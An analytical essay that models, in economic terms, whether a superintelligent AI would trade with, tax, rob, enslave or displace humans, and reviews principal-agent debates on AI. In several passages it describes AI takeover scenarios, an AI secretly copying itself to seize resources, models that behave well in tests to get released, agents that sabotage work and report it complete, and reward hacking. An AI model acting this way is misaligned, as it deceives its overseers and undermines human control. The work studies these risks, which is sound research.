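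Humans also have to keep their side of the bargain. Thompson follows Leeson in assuming that they will, because if they make nothing, the ASI will return and take what little they have. Neither model includes the effort people save by breaking the promise. Suppose making the zinc takes effort worth 20 to them, and the ASI could take back only 5. They would keep the advance and make nothing, and an ASI that foresaw this would not pay. Having few possessions makes people poor targets for theft, but it also means they have little to lose if they default. The form of payment also affects how much the ASI could take back. Leeson's villagers were paid largely in goods like alcohol and tobacco, which the caravan could not take back because they were soon used up, whereas an ASI that paid in machinery could repossess it.

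Some kinds of wealth cannot be withheld. Leeson noted that villages whose wealth was in people and livestock could not make it disappear, and so had more to fear from raiders. If plundering such a village is worth *W*, and *W* is more than the caravan could earn by staying at home, the caravan trades only if its discount factor is above *W* / *E*. Humans facing an ASI would have land, power stations and their own bodies, regardless of what they chose to produce. If these were worth 45 to the ASI, it would trade only if β were above 0.9. If they were worth more than 50, the ASI would take them however patient it was.

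Leeson's villages partly remedied this by demanding tribute from traders before doing business. A patient trader would pay up to β*E* − *W* for the right to trade, which helped cover the losses from impatient ones. With β = 0.95, *E* = 50 and *W* = 45, the villages could charge at most 2.5, so the remedy helps least when plunder is most tempting.

Finally, Thompson treats humanity as a single player. One person's surplus adds almost nothing to the total that tempts the ASI, so each person might as well make a little extra, but if everyone does this, the total becomes worth stealing. Olson argued that large groups rarely solve such problems voluntarily, because each member bears the full burden of their own restraint and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Eight billion people would find it harder to keep stocks low than a village would, where a headman could perhaps manage it.

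### Is credit worse for humans than taxation?

Thompson says that human welfare gets worse with each extension of the model, and that humans are worse off in the last game than under an ASI that taxes them, but his own payoffs imply the opposite. A taxed population takes a loss every year. In the last game, a patient ASI leaves humans with the highest payoff in the model, the same as from ordinary trade. An impatient ASI leaves them with a low payoff, but Thompson still ranks it above the losses they suffer when the ASI takes things from them.

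His claim could be right with different payoffs. In the zinc example, people kept 40 tonnes after tax. If bare subsistence is 20 tonnes, they would rather pay the tax than have the ASI ignore them. They might even prefer the tax to trading on credit. Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could pay producers barely more than they would have had without trade. An ASI that was the only buyer could do the same and leave people with, say, 21 tonnes. Whether people do better under trade or tax depends on how many AIs are bidding for human output, and Thompson's single figure for the gains from trade doesn't account for this.

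### What "avoiding catastrophe" means

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot enforce their rules, have no exit option, and face an impatient ASI. This follows from his games if the worst outcome means that the ASI takes everything every year. But one safeguard does not fully make up for the lack of another. An impatient ASI with rivals still robs humans of everything once, and the exit option improves only the years after that.

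Thompson uses "catastrophe" to mean this complete confiscation. If an ASI instead taxes humans for ever, as heavily as it profitably can, he counts catastrophe as avoided, although he accepts that human welfare would be far from ideal. Many people who worry about ASI use the word more broadly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Thompson quotes, warns that humans could end up "permanently disempowered". People who must pay tax for ever to a ruler they cannot remove are permanently disempowered, so in Carlsmith's terms Thompson's third game ends badly even when the ASI is patient.

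More importantly, extinction is not possible in the model. Even after the ASI has stolen everything, humans survive and make another 10 units a year for it to take. The ASI has no option to kill everyone, so the model gives no direct evidence that incentives would keep a real ASI from doing so.

Thompson ends with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest rather than his benevolence. Smith's butcher worked under laws that stopped him from robbing his customers. Leeson opens with another passage, in which Smith says that a property owner can sleep securely only under a magistrate's protection.

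### Adding displacement

Tyler Cowen recommended the paper on Marginal Revolution, saying that the point was to build up a literature and that no single paper should be the last word. The following extension, which is not in Thompson's paper, adds displacement, an obvious addition.

Suppose the ASI can displace humans at a one-off cost *K*, which covers the fighting and the machines needed to replace human workers. It takes everything humans have now, worth *S*, and from the next year on it earns *M* a year by using their resources itself. Displacement is then worth

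*S* − *K* + δ*M* / (1 − δ).

Let *K* be 200 and *M* be 60, and keep the earlier values for the rest. The best choice now changes twice as the ASI becomes more patient:

| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Displace | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −40 | Steal |
| 0.75 | 130 | 160 | 80 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 1,040 | Displace |

Below 0.67, the ASI steals, as before. Above that it taxes, because displacement costs a lot at the start and pays off slowly. But the yearly gain of 20 over taxation eventually covers the cost if the ASI is willing to wait. Comparing the formulas for taxing and displacing shows that it displaces humans once

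δ ≥ (*K* + *T* − *S*) / (*K* + *M* − *S*),

which is 140/160, or 0.875.

If *M* is larger than *T*, raising the cost of displacement only raises the patience an ASI needs to prefer it. With *K* at 1,000 instead of 200, the threshold is about 0.98, which an ASI that planned for millennia might well exceed. If *M* is smaller than *T*, the threshold is above 1, and even a perfectly patient ASI prefers to tax. Humans are therefore safe from displacement by a very patient ASI only if they yield more in tax than it could make from their resources without them. If they yield less, Thompson's point that a digital mind has no natural lifespan is a reason to worry, because the long-lived ASI that he expects to tax humans is also the kind that would displace them.

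*M* probably would not stay fixed either. An ASI with few robots might earn only 20 a year from human land and would have good reason to keep the people on it. As its robots improved, *M* could rise past 40. Olson likened the stationary bandit to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle as a wolf would not, but a rancher may also sell the herd and plant wheat when wheat pays better. Similarly, a patient ASI might tax humans for decades and displace them when it no longer needed them, so a long period of peaceful taxation would not show that humans were safe.

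Some evidence suggests that human governments respond to a similar comparison. In the model in *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015), mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labour is unproductive. Political polarisation and limits on how the groups can share the money also raise the risk. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups support the role of oil, gas and diamonds. In the terms used here, people are in most danger when *M* is high and *T* is low. These killings took place between groups of humans competing for power, so they are weak evidence of how likely an ASI would be to do the same, but they suggest that a ruler's stake in its subjects' output can be too small to protect them.

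### Should developers make AIs short-sighted?

Some safety researchers would like AIs to care mainly about the near future. Thompson cites Carlsmith and the philosopher Elliott Thornley for the view that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Both usually mean giving something up now for a later gain. Suppose an AI could use 10 units of resources today to secretly copy itself to other computers, which would let it seize 100 units in five years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the 100 units are worth 77 today, so the AI would go ahead. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth about 3, so it would not. Grace's chess player has no use for wealth for the same reason.

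Thompson replies that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire, because in his second and third games the impatient ASI is the one that steals everything. Short-sightedness can also make punishment a weaker deterrent. If a theft brings in 100 now and a penalty of 150 next year, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 expects to lose 35 and does not steal, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 expects to gain 25 and steals. This problem does not arise in Thompson's first game, where the penalty is immediate.

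The two sides are largely discussing different stages. Thompson asks what an ASI will do once it can take whatever it likes, while the case for short-sightedness is about whether an AI would work its way into that position. A short-sighted AI is less likely to get there by its own efforts, but more dangerous if it gets there anyway, for instance because a developer gives it control of something valuable. Which effect matters more depends on how AIs are likely to gain power, which Thompson's model does not address.

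Displacement weakens his side of the argument. Once *M* exceeds *T*, a short-sighted ASI steals, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one removes humans altogether. A developer who could choose the discount factor would want one in the middle range, and would need to know *S*, *T*, *K* and *M* to find it. In Thompson's last game, the impatient ASI ignores people rather than robbing them, because they have nothing worth taking.

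### Slavery and bribes

In his conclusion, Thompson asks whether an ASI might enslave humans, and says this fits naturally into his framework. One way to model enslavement is as a tax on labour that nobody can escape by working less. The ASI would enslave people if their forced output, less the cost of guarding them, exceeded what it could collect in ordinary tax. Olson uses this reasoning to explain why hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves: a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to support a guard. An ASI could probably guard people at much lower cost. Suppose forced labour yields 70 a year. If guarding costs 35, the ASI prefers to collect its tax of 40. If guarding costs 5, it prefers slavery, which brings in 65. That is more than the 60 it could earn by displacing people, so slavery would keep them alive. It would also end the bargaining in the last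 game, because people cannot threaten to produce nothing if the ASI can force them to work.

Thompson suggests that humans could bribe an ASI to stop harming them if the harm is only a side effect. He takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in a 1960 article on social cost that if bargaining costs are low enough, the party causing a harm and the party suffering it can reach a deal whenever preventing the harm costs less than the harm itself. If heat from an ASI's factories ruins crops worth 500 and cooling equipment costs 50, any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off. Thompson adds that humans have more reason to find a way to pay when the harm is larger.

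Humans may still be unable to pay. A threat to everyone's life would make people willing to give up all they have, but if that is worth only 30 to the ASI, it won't spend 50 on cooling. Humans also need to offer something that the ASI wants and cannot take, which in practice means future output. They could promise 60 units of zinc at the end of every year in which the ASI runs the cooling equipment. Each year the ASI would compare a cost of 50 now with 60 later, and it would cooperate if its discount factor were at least 0.83 and it trusted humans to deliver. But once humans start paying for restraint, an ASI that had no plans to build hot factories has a reason to threaten to build some.

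## Historical cases of the strong trading with or robbing the weak

Thompson based his taxing ASI on Olson's model and his ASI that pays in advance on Leeson's. Olson and Leeson built their models to explain human history, and whether the models also apply to ASI depends on why strong groups have spared weak ones. The strong groups might have needed the weaker group's labour, faced serious losses if they fought it, or known that it could leave.

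### Treaties and battles in North America

European settlers came to North America with royal charters to land that Native American tribes already held. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why whites first bargained for most of this land and later fought for it. In their model, as The American Conservative describes it, the choice depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, and clear land rights that other tribes recognise lower the cost of negotiating.

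Anderson and McChesney's evidence includes a count of treaties and battles with Native American tribes. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. Anderson and McChesney link the change to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted a tribe's land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia.

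Suppose settlers can buy a valley for 40 or seize it and suffer losses equivalent to 60 in deaths and ruined harvests. They would buy it. But if a federal army bears 50 of the 60, the settlers lose only 10 by seizing the valley, so they prefer war even though the total losses are the same.

This explains low prices better than it explains battles. A tribe that expected to lose the valley anyway would do better to sell it for 5 than to fight, and the settlers would save money too. Some tribes seem to have faced this choice. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to push down the prices it paid in treaties, so some of the treaties in the count were closer to robbery than to trade. When the two sides fought, something else must have stopped them from agreeing on even a bad treaty. The army's own interest may have been one cause. A review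 published by the Independent Institute reports Anderson's claim that Indian wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight.

The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830. If that is right, the army of the 1840s did not start the fighting, though it may have made it worse.

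The settlers wanted land much more than they wanted the tribes' labour. Tribes could leave, and at first they often gave up their claims when settlers moved in, but this gave the settlers the land they wanted. The settlers held back mainly because they would suffer losses in a fight. An ASI would risk similar losses for as long as humans could damage its data centres or power supply. That risk would fall as it built machines to defend its infrastructure, and once it had those machines, using them against people would take few extra resources.

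### Caravans and villages in west central Africa

The African villagers that Leeson studied could neither fight the traders nor leave. A typical trading caravan had 70 or 80 people, and the traders controlled the supply of guns. Most villages had no defences, and the villagers rarely travelled far from the forests where they gathered rubber and beeswax and hunted elephants for ivory. If a village was too strong for one caravan, the traders could choose a weaker village or fetch more men from the coast.

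Trade still continued. By the end of the nineteenth century, Angola's legitimate exports from producers in the remote interior came to almost $4 million a year. The European traveller Paul Pogge reported that traders paid hunters and rubber gatherers in advance, then waited months or years for the goods. Leeson argues that these debts protected the villagers, because a trader who was owed ivory needed his debtors alive and healthy and had a reason to stop other caravans from robbing them.

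The best evidence for his account is that travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the nineteenth century but mentioned it often in the second. Angola banned the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858, and caravans turned increasingly to ivory, rubber and wax. The rise in credit fits the theory because villagers could leave rubber in the forest but could not hide themselves from slavers. It also fits another explanation: gathering rubber takes months, and poor villagers needed an advance to live on while they did it, a kind of credit that is common even where nobody fears bandits.

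Credit did not end the violence either. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron wrote that caravans robbed their way through areas where people had no guns. When one chief could not pay his debt, the trader seized ten men and ten goats.

These villagers survived because the caravans needed their labour. A few dozen traders passing through could not hunt the elephants and tap the rubber themselves. An ASI without robots would also need human labour, but one with enough robots could gather resources itself.

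### A warlord and a roving bandit in China

Olson got the idea of the stationary bandit from a biography of Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Feng was unusually active in suppressing bandits and defeated the large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Olson developed his theory to explain why most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred a man who robbed them continuously to bandits who robbed them and left.

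One warlord is not enough to test the theory. Olson's broader evidence is that civilisation made great progress under autocrats, from the empire of Akkad to the French Revolution. He concedes in a note that many of the most remarkable advances came from places that were not dictatorships, such as Athens and the Dutch Republic. He also says that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property. The protection that subjects had under such rulers was therefore temporary.

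In Olson's account, a secure hold on territory turns a roving bandit into a ruler. He points out that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or sea. Such land was easy to defend, and a defeated tribe had nowhere else to support itself. These people were worth taxing partly because they could not leave. They survived because the ruler lived on what they produced, but an ASI might not need what humans produce.

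In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits behave as Olson says. He objects that Olson treats them almost as profit-maximisers, and names Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson's article contains a partial answer. Autocrats spend most of their takings on armies and prestige, and he credits Stalin with finding ways to extract a larger share of output than any earlier kind of regime. That may explain why Soviet citizens were poor, but not why Stalin had so many of them killed. A paperclip maximiser might fit the theory better than Stalin did, since it would have no ideology or personal enemies, but it would also get rid of people without hesitation once that served its goal better than keeping them.

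### English kings and Jewish lenders

Medieval England provides the closest historical parallel to an ASI that taxes people for a while and then stops needing them. In *Confiscation by the Ruler*, Barzel (1992) asked why kings protected Jewish lenders' property for more than a century before taking it, when they could have seized it at any time.

Jews came to England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, and the crown largely enforced the ban. Jews could lend to Christians at interest but could do almost no other business with them. They usually charged about 43 per cent a year, and the king taxed the profits. By one estimate, the tax raised £3,000 a year in the late twelfth century, a seventh of royal revenue. A historian told Barzel that the estimate understates the king's total revenue, so the share may have been smaller. In the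 1190s the crown set up a compulsory register of loans, which made debts easier to collect and to tax.

A king who seized the loans could collect the principal but could not go on charging interest. Suppose the lenders have £10,000 out on loan and pay the king £2,000 a year in tax. If he seized the money and earned 10 per cent on it, he would get only £1,000 a year, so he protects the lenders. If competition then forces them to charge less, and the most he can collect in tax falls to £500 a year, he gains more by seizing everything.

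The competition came from Italian lenders, who began business in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. The crown did not make them register their loans, so Barzel presumes that it did not tax them. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of all the Jews' movable property, and over the next two decades further taxes ruined them. Barzel suggests that the king acted slowly because the Jewish lenders' skills were useful to him until others could replace them. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews who remained.

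Barzel calls his evidence "rather spotty". He cannot explain why the Italians felt safe from a king who robbed their competitors. He accepts that widespread hostility to Jews apparently lay behind the expulsion, but that hostility does not explain why kings protected Jewish lenders for so long or how they treated converts. A Jew who became a Christian lost the right to charge interest, and the king confiscated his property. A king who cared mainly about religion would probably have rewarded him.

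Jewish moneylenders in medieval England were safe while the king needed their work. They lost that safety when Italian lenders could do it instead, though they had done nothing to provoke the change. An ASI's robots could replace human workers in the same way. The expelled Jews could at least go to other countries, though France expelled its Jews in 1306. If one ASI controlled the whole world, the people it no longer needed would have nowhere to go.

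### How an ASI would differ from a human conqueror

All of these strong parties were human, and much of what restrained them came from that.

The strong in these cases depended on human labour, though not always on the labour of the people they threatened. No king could replace his peasants with machines, so killing all of them would have left him without food. An ASI might depend on people in the same way at first, but it could work to end that dependence. This difference puts humans in a much worse position, because the need for labour was the main protection for the weak in three of the four cases. American horses are a closer precedent than any conquered people, since their owners replaced them with machines.

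Conquerors also needed the same air and water as their victims, so even the cruellest had reason not to poison everything. An ASI that ran on electricity could ruin the atmosphere and go on working. But shared needs also caused fighting, as when settlers wanted the valleys where tribes lived because both groups needed food. An ASI might settle for deserts or sites in space and leave good farmland alone while it had enough energy and materials elsewhere. This difference therefore helps humans early on but harms them if the ASI keeps expanding.

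Human conquerors could not copy themselves. It took about twenty years to raise a soldier, and a caravan that lost its men had to recruit more. An ASI with spare chips could produce another thousand skilled commanders or engineers almost at once, though it would still have to build bodies for them. Copying would make both fighting and replacing workers cheaper. Olson blamed short-sighted rule on uncertainty over succession. That uncertainty would matter less to a ruler that could leave an exact copy in charge, which would benefit humans, but only while the ruler still needed them.

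Finally, conquerors were divided among themselves. Some African villagers in regular contact with the coast asked higher prices than Cameron could afford. Portuguese rule in Angola also brought laws against slavery, and although some traders broke them, they helped shift the trade towards ivory and rubber. Humans under a single ASI would have no rival buyers and no outside government to pass such laws.

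Division among the strong does not always help the weak. Finley and Koyama (2018), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, studied attacks on Jews in the Holy Roman Empire during the Black Death. Persecution was more intense in communities under archbishops, bishops and free cities than in those under the emperor. They suggest that where power was fragmented, rulers competed harder for the income from Jewish moneylending, which left Jews more vulnerable in a crisis. Several ASIs competing for the same people might treat them better to attract them, or take their resources quickly before another ASI could.

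### The cases that left few records

Historical records may understate how often strong groups destroyed weaker ones, because a people wiped out in a year may leave almost nothing, while one that traded with a stronger neighbour for a century leaves contracts, tax rolls and descendants. Suppose that 40 out of 100 meetings between strong and weak groups end in the destruction of the weaker one. If records survive for 90 per cent of the other 60 meetings but only 25 per cent of those 40, historians will know of 54 cases of survival and 10 of destruction. They will estimate the rate of destruction at 16 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

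The African evidence is open to this bias. Leeson relied on the reports of about twenty European travellers, many of them traders, who could describe bargaining only in villages that still existed when they arrived. Few of the villagers wrote accounts of their own. Olson similarly argues that because the winners write history, ruling families attribute the origins of their rule to noble motives and play down the violence.

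Records can also be biased toward violence, because people remember a massacre longer than an uneventful year of trade. Anderson and McChesney gave proper weight to the treaties in a history that many readers knew mainly for its wars, but their count of battles can miss killings that nobody called a battle.

Selection bias is a further problem. Economists looking for cooperation without law tend to study places where they expect to find it, so their examples can show that the strong sometimes spare the weak, but not how often. A better estimate would include every known meeting between very unequal groups, even those that ended in extermination. There would still be no case in which the stronger side could do without any human labour.

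## Principals and agents: how much could AI agents take?

An AI system usually begins by working for somebody, whereas kings and caravans took from people who had never hired them. It may gain power because people keep giving it more to do. Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Their interests differ and the agent knows things that the principal doesn't, so the agent can often keep something for itself. Since 2019, economists and AI safety researchers have argued about how much agents could keep if they were far more intelligent than their principals.

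### Why an agent earns more than it needs

Suppose a company hires an agent for a project that brings in 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Careful work costs the agent 10, perhaps in computing power it would rather use on something else, and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The company sees only whether the project succeeded. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to be careful, so the company offers a bonus *b* for success. The agent works carefully if

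0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which means that the bonus must be at least 25. With that bonus, a careful agent expects to gain 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10. It would have accepted zero, so the 10 is an agency rent: what an agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot fully observe or punish it.

Competition between agents does not remove this rent. A rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 20, but it would then expect to gain 6 from careful work and 8 from careless work, so the company should expect careless work. A fine for failure would remove the rent. If the company could pay 15 for success and collect 10 for failure, success would still be worth 25 more to the agent than failure, but the agent's expected gain would be zero.

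The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that selling the project to the agent also works if the agent has enough money and does not mind risk. The agent would pay up to 70 in advance, keep the 100 if the project succeeded, and work carefully in its own interest. The company would get up to 70 instead of the 60 it expects after paying bonuses. In this example, the agent therefore earns a rent only because it has nothing of its own to lose.

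The rent also depends on how well the company can tell good work from bad. Suppose the agent learns to disguise careless work, so that it passes inspection 70 per cent of the time but succeeds only 40 per cent. To get good work, the company would have to raise the bonus to 100, which would raise the rent to 70 and leave the company nothing. The company would do better to pay no bonus and accept careless work, which brings in 40 on average. The agent then earns no rent, but the company makes a third less than before. Economists call this second kind of loss agency failure. The possibility of agency failure limits what the agent can take, because a principal can stop paying for good work when it becomes too expensive.

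### An agent that can take everything

The worst that this agent can do is work carelessly. Now suppose it also controls the company's whole stock, worth *S*, and could run off with it. The company would catch it half the time and could then impose a penalty worth 200 to the agent, so the expected penalty is 100. The agent stays honest only if its rent from the job is at least

*S* − 100.

If the stock is worth 110, the agent needs a rent of 10 to stay honest, which it already earns from the bonus. For a stock of 1,000 it needs 900, and for a stock of a million it needs 999,900, because once the stake exceeds the expected penalty, every extra unit of stake requires an extra unit of rent. With a stock of 1,000, the principal therefore gives up nine-tenths of it even if the agent stays honest.

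Spreading the payment over time makes it look more affordable. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, a rent of 90 a year is worth 900 today, which is enough to protect the stock of 1,000. The company could also divide the stock among ten agents, each controlling 100, and none of them would need any rent to stay honest. This works only if the agents do not steal together and the company can still catch and punish each one. If it cannot punish anyone, each agent needs a rent equal to everything it controls.

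### Do cleverer agents cost their principals more?

The dispute began with *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes people gradually losing control of a world that runs on AI, at first without anyone stealing anything. Trial and error is good at reaching goals that can be measured quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but much worse at helping Bob work out whether he should. As AI improves, people would use it to pursue measurable substitutes for what they want, and these would slowly diverge from their actual goals. The police, for example, might cut the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints.

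Christiano expects people to notice and correct such failures for a while, and to get richer in the meantime. Eventually, he thinks, the corrections will become too complicated for people to work out, so they will have to rely on AI for those too. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he pictured a world where very few humans understand the most important fields.

The second half of Christiano's scenario is more violent. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever scores well, and scoring well would help an influence-seeking system gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because many goals would lead a system to seek influence, but he notes that training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to fake having them. If influence-seeking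 systems did spread, they would be useful and well behaved until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Then a war or a cyberattack might prompt many of them to stop cooperating at about the same time.

The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* He read Christiano as predicting that agency rents and failures would grow so large that people ended up worse off than without AI. Hanson thought it more plausible that rents and failures would grow in proportion to the work. If every figure in the bonus example is ten times larger, the agent's rent rises from 10 to 100, but the company's profit rises from 60 to 600.

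Hanson also argued that economists had studied agency problems at length without finding that smarter agents were worse for their principals. They had found that these problems are harder when agents can hide more, results are noisier, the parties are impatient or dislike risk, or agents can easily coordinate. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson treats as infinitely smart, yet the agents still earn only modest rents. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers, and suspected the child would do better. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different should have to show why.

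The point about perfect rationality is weaker than it sounds. As a reader on LessWrong objected, a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot compare clever agents with less clever ones. The agents also choose from a few actions listed by the economist, such as careful or careless work, while a cleverer agent in real life may think of others. Intelligence could raise or lower the rent. An agent that could do careful work at a cost of 1 instead of 10 would need a bonus of only 2.5 and earn a rent of 1. An agent clever enough to disguise bad work would make good work unaffordable, as in the earlier example.

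Christiano did not accept Hanson's reading. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said Christiano had told him that he was worried about the redistribution of wealth and had not been describing an agency problem. Hanson said he was baffled, because he had taken agency to be the whole point.

Ordinary rents could be enough for Christiano's scenario if the AIs saved them. Suppose humans own wealth of 1,000, which grows by 2 per cent a year after consumption. AIs have saved 10 from their rents and reinvest everything at 8 per cent. After 81 years the AIs own slightly more than the humans, even if they earn no more rents. The humans are about five times as rich as when they started, and nothing has been stolen from them, but they control less than half of the world's wealth. Hanson accepts that AIs might come to own most capital in this way if the law let them save. He calls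 this a well-known concern, distinct from the one he was answering.

### Who would catch a dishonest AI?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered Hanson's example of the child ruler with historical cases. Edward V of England was a boy when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old King Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest rents because they study places where courts, police or rivals punish an agent who goes too far. In politics, principals have often lacked such protection, and agents have taken everything from them, including their lives.

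Armstrong's examples came partly from a list of deposed child rulers, which leaves out children who reigned safely. Another reader pointed out that the useful comparison is with adult rulers. If advisers deposed adults just as often, the gap in ability between the child and the adviser would not have been the problem. Armstrong's point about punishment still holds, since he himself noted that advisers have overthrown plenty of adults. In the stolen stock example, the agent's cleverness matters only if it changes the size of the stake, the chance of getting caught or the penalty.

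A very capable AI might well change the chance of getting caught. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists several things that a human or AI supervisor cannot easily see. Each AI agent works from its own documents and instructions, its parameters are very hard to interpret, and its explanation may not match the reasoning it used. Supervisors could read everything an agent did, but if that took longer than doing the task themselves, they would have no reason to delegate it.

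Rauba and colleagues use two standard ideas from economics to describe scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its principal does not share. Moral hazard means an agent takes actions the principal cannot see, as when a coding agent sabotages part of a program and reports that the work is complete. Adverse selection means the agent hides what kind of agent it is before the principal takes it on. For example, a misaligned model may behave well in tests so that its developer will release it, much as a dealer may hide the faults in a used car to sell it.

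Economists have remedies for both problems, and *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to organisations that adopt AI, which would test a model before adopting it and then check its output. An honest car dealer can also offer a warranty, which is informative because it would cost more to honour on a bad car. Good behaviour in tests is a poorer signal, since a misaligned model may be able to produce it as easily as an aligned one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking at how willingly an AI asks for human input, because human corrections would hinder a misaligned system more. They acknowledge that such a system could ask only about matters on which it already agreed with people.

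Punishment may be as difficult as detection. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when agents make decisions nobody can interpret and act faster and on a larger scale than people can. He gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or who pays if it harms someone. Kolt thinks governing such agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make their activities visible.

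### What agency models leave out

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economics of agency and interviewed several specialists to see whether it favoured Hanson or Christiano. They concluded that it does very little to settle the question. Despite a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models of mistaken or short-sighted people, a cleverer company exploits its customers, and the company is the principal.

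They also found that small changes in the assumptions change the results a great deal, so nobody can look up how large AI agents' rents will be. In the bonus example, too, the agent's rent is 10 when careless work passes 40 per cent of the time, but would be about 1.4 if it passed 10 per cent of the time.

Rents are also too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. If an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, the employer is much worse off, but the employee's rent is unchanged. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected AIs to earn the usual level of rents and to do most of the harm later, with the influence they had gained. Agency models do not cover that later stage.

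In most models, courts enforce whatever the parties agree. Carlier and Davidson agreed with Armstrong that this would be implausible if AI very quickly became much more powerful than human institutions. But they thought the assumption might hold while AIs were about as capable as people, because people who could not enforce agreements with AIs would soon notice and stop using them. This argument requires the failures to appear early, so it would not apply to the systems in Christiano's scenario, which behave well until people cannot do without them.

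Many warnings about ASI involve a principal who does not know what the agent could do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people slowly suffocate. Economists nearly always assume in their models that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out this kind of accident.

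The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted did not expect to learn much by dropping this assumption, because a model that includes an unforeseen catastrophe will predict one. A commenter replied that people find the supply and demand model useful even though its conclusions also follow quite directly from its assumptions. That is fair, but no such model could show whether a developer had overlooked something.

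### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI objectives to incomplete contracts, which do not cover every circumstance. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably does not settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because thinking and drafting take time, and because a court could not verify some of the terms they would like. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around collecting points without finishing the race.

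Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the danger with a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, even though the contract does not mention it. She knows from law and custom that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult these outside rules. A fixed instruction to protect vases would not be enough, because breaking one might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

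Economists also know that paying for the measurable part of a job can damage the rest. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though scores are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that if designers have no reliable way to reward a self-driving car for courtesy to other drivers, they may need to reward it less for speed than they could.

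Incomplete contracts between people are tolerable partly because the parties can renegotiate. An AI powerful enough to resist changes to its objective might have to be compensated for accepting them, and the compensation required would depend on its old objective.

### Optimising an objective with something missing

The harm from a gap between the agent's objective and the principal's depends on how hard the agent optimizes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. In the paper's main example, a website ranks posts by advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares cannot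 exceed 100.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that the website has 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources towards the first two, all four reach 5 and utility rises to 20. The person is pleased, but the robot keeps going. When revenue and engagement reach 7 and the others have fallen to 1, utility is back at 16. The robot then cuts diversity and well-being to zero to gain another 1 per cent of revenue and engagement, and utility drops to about 14.1.

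Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every feature missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted feature can fall very low.

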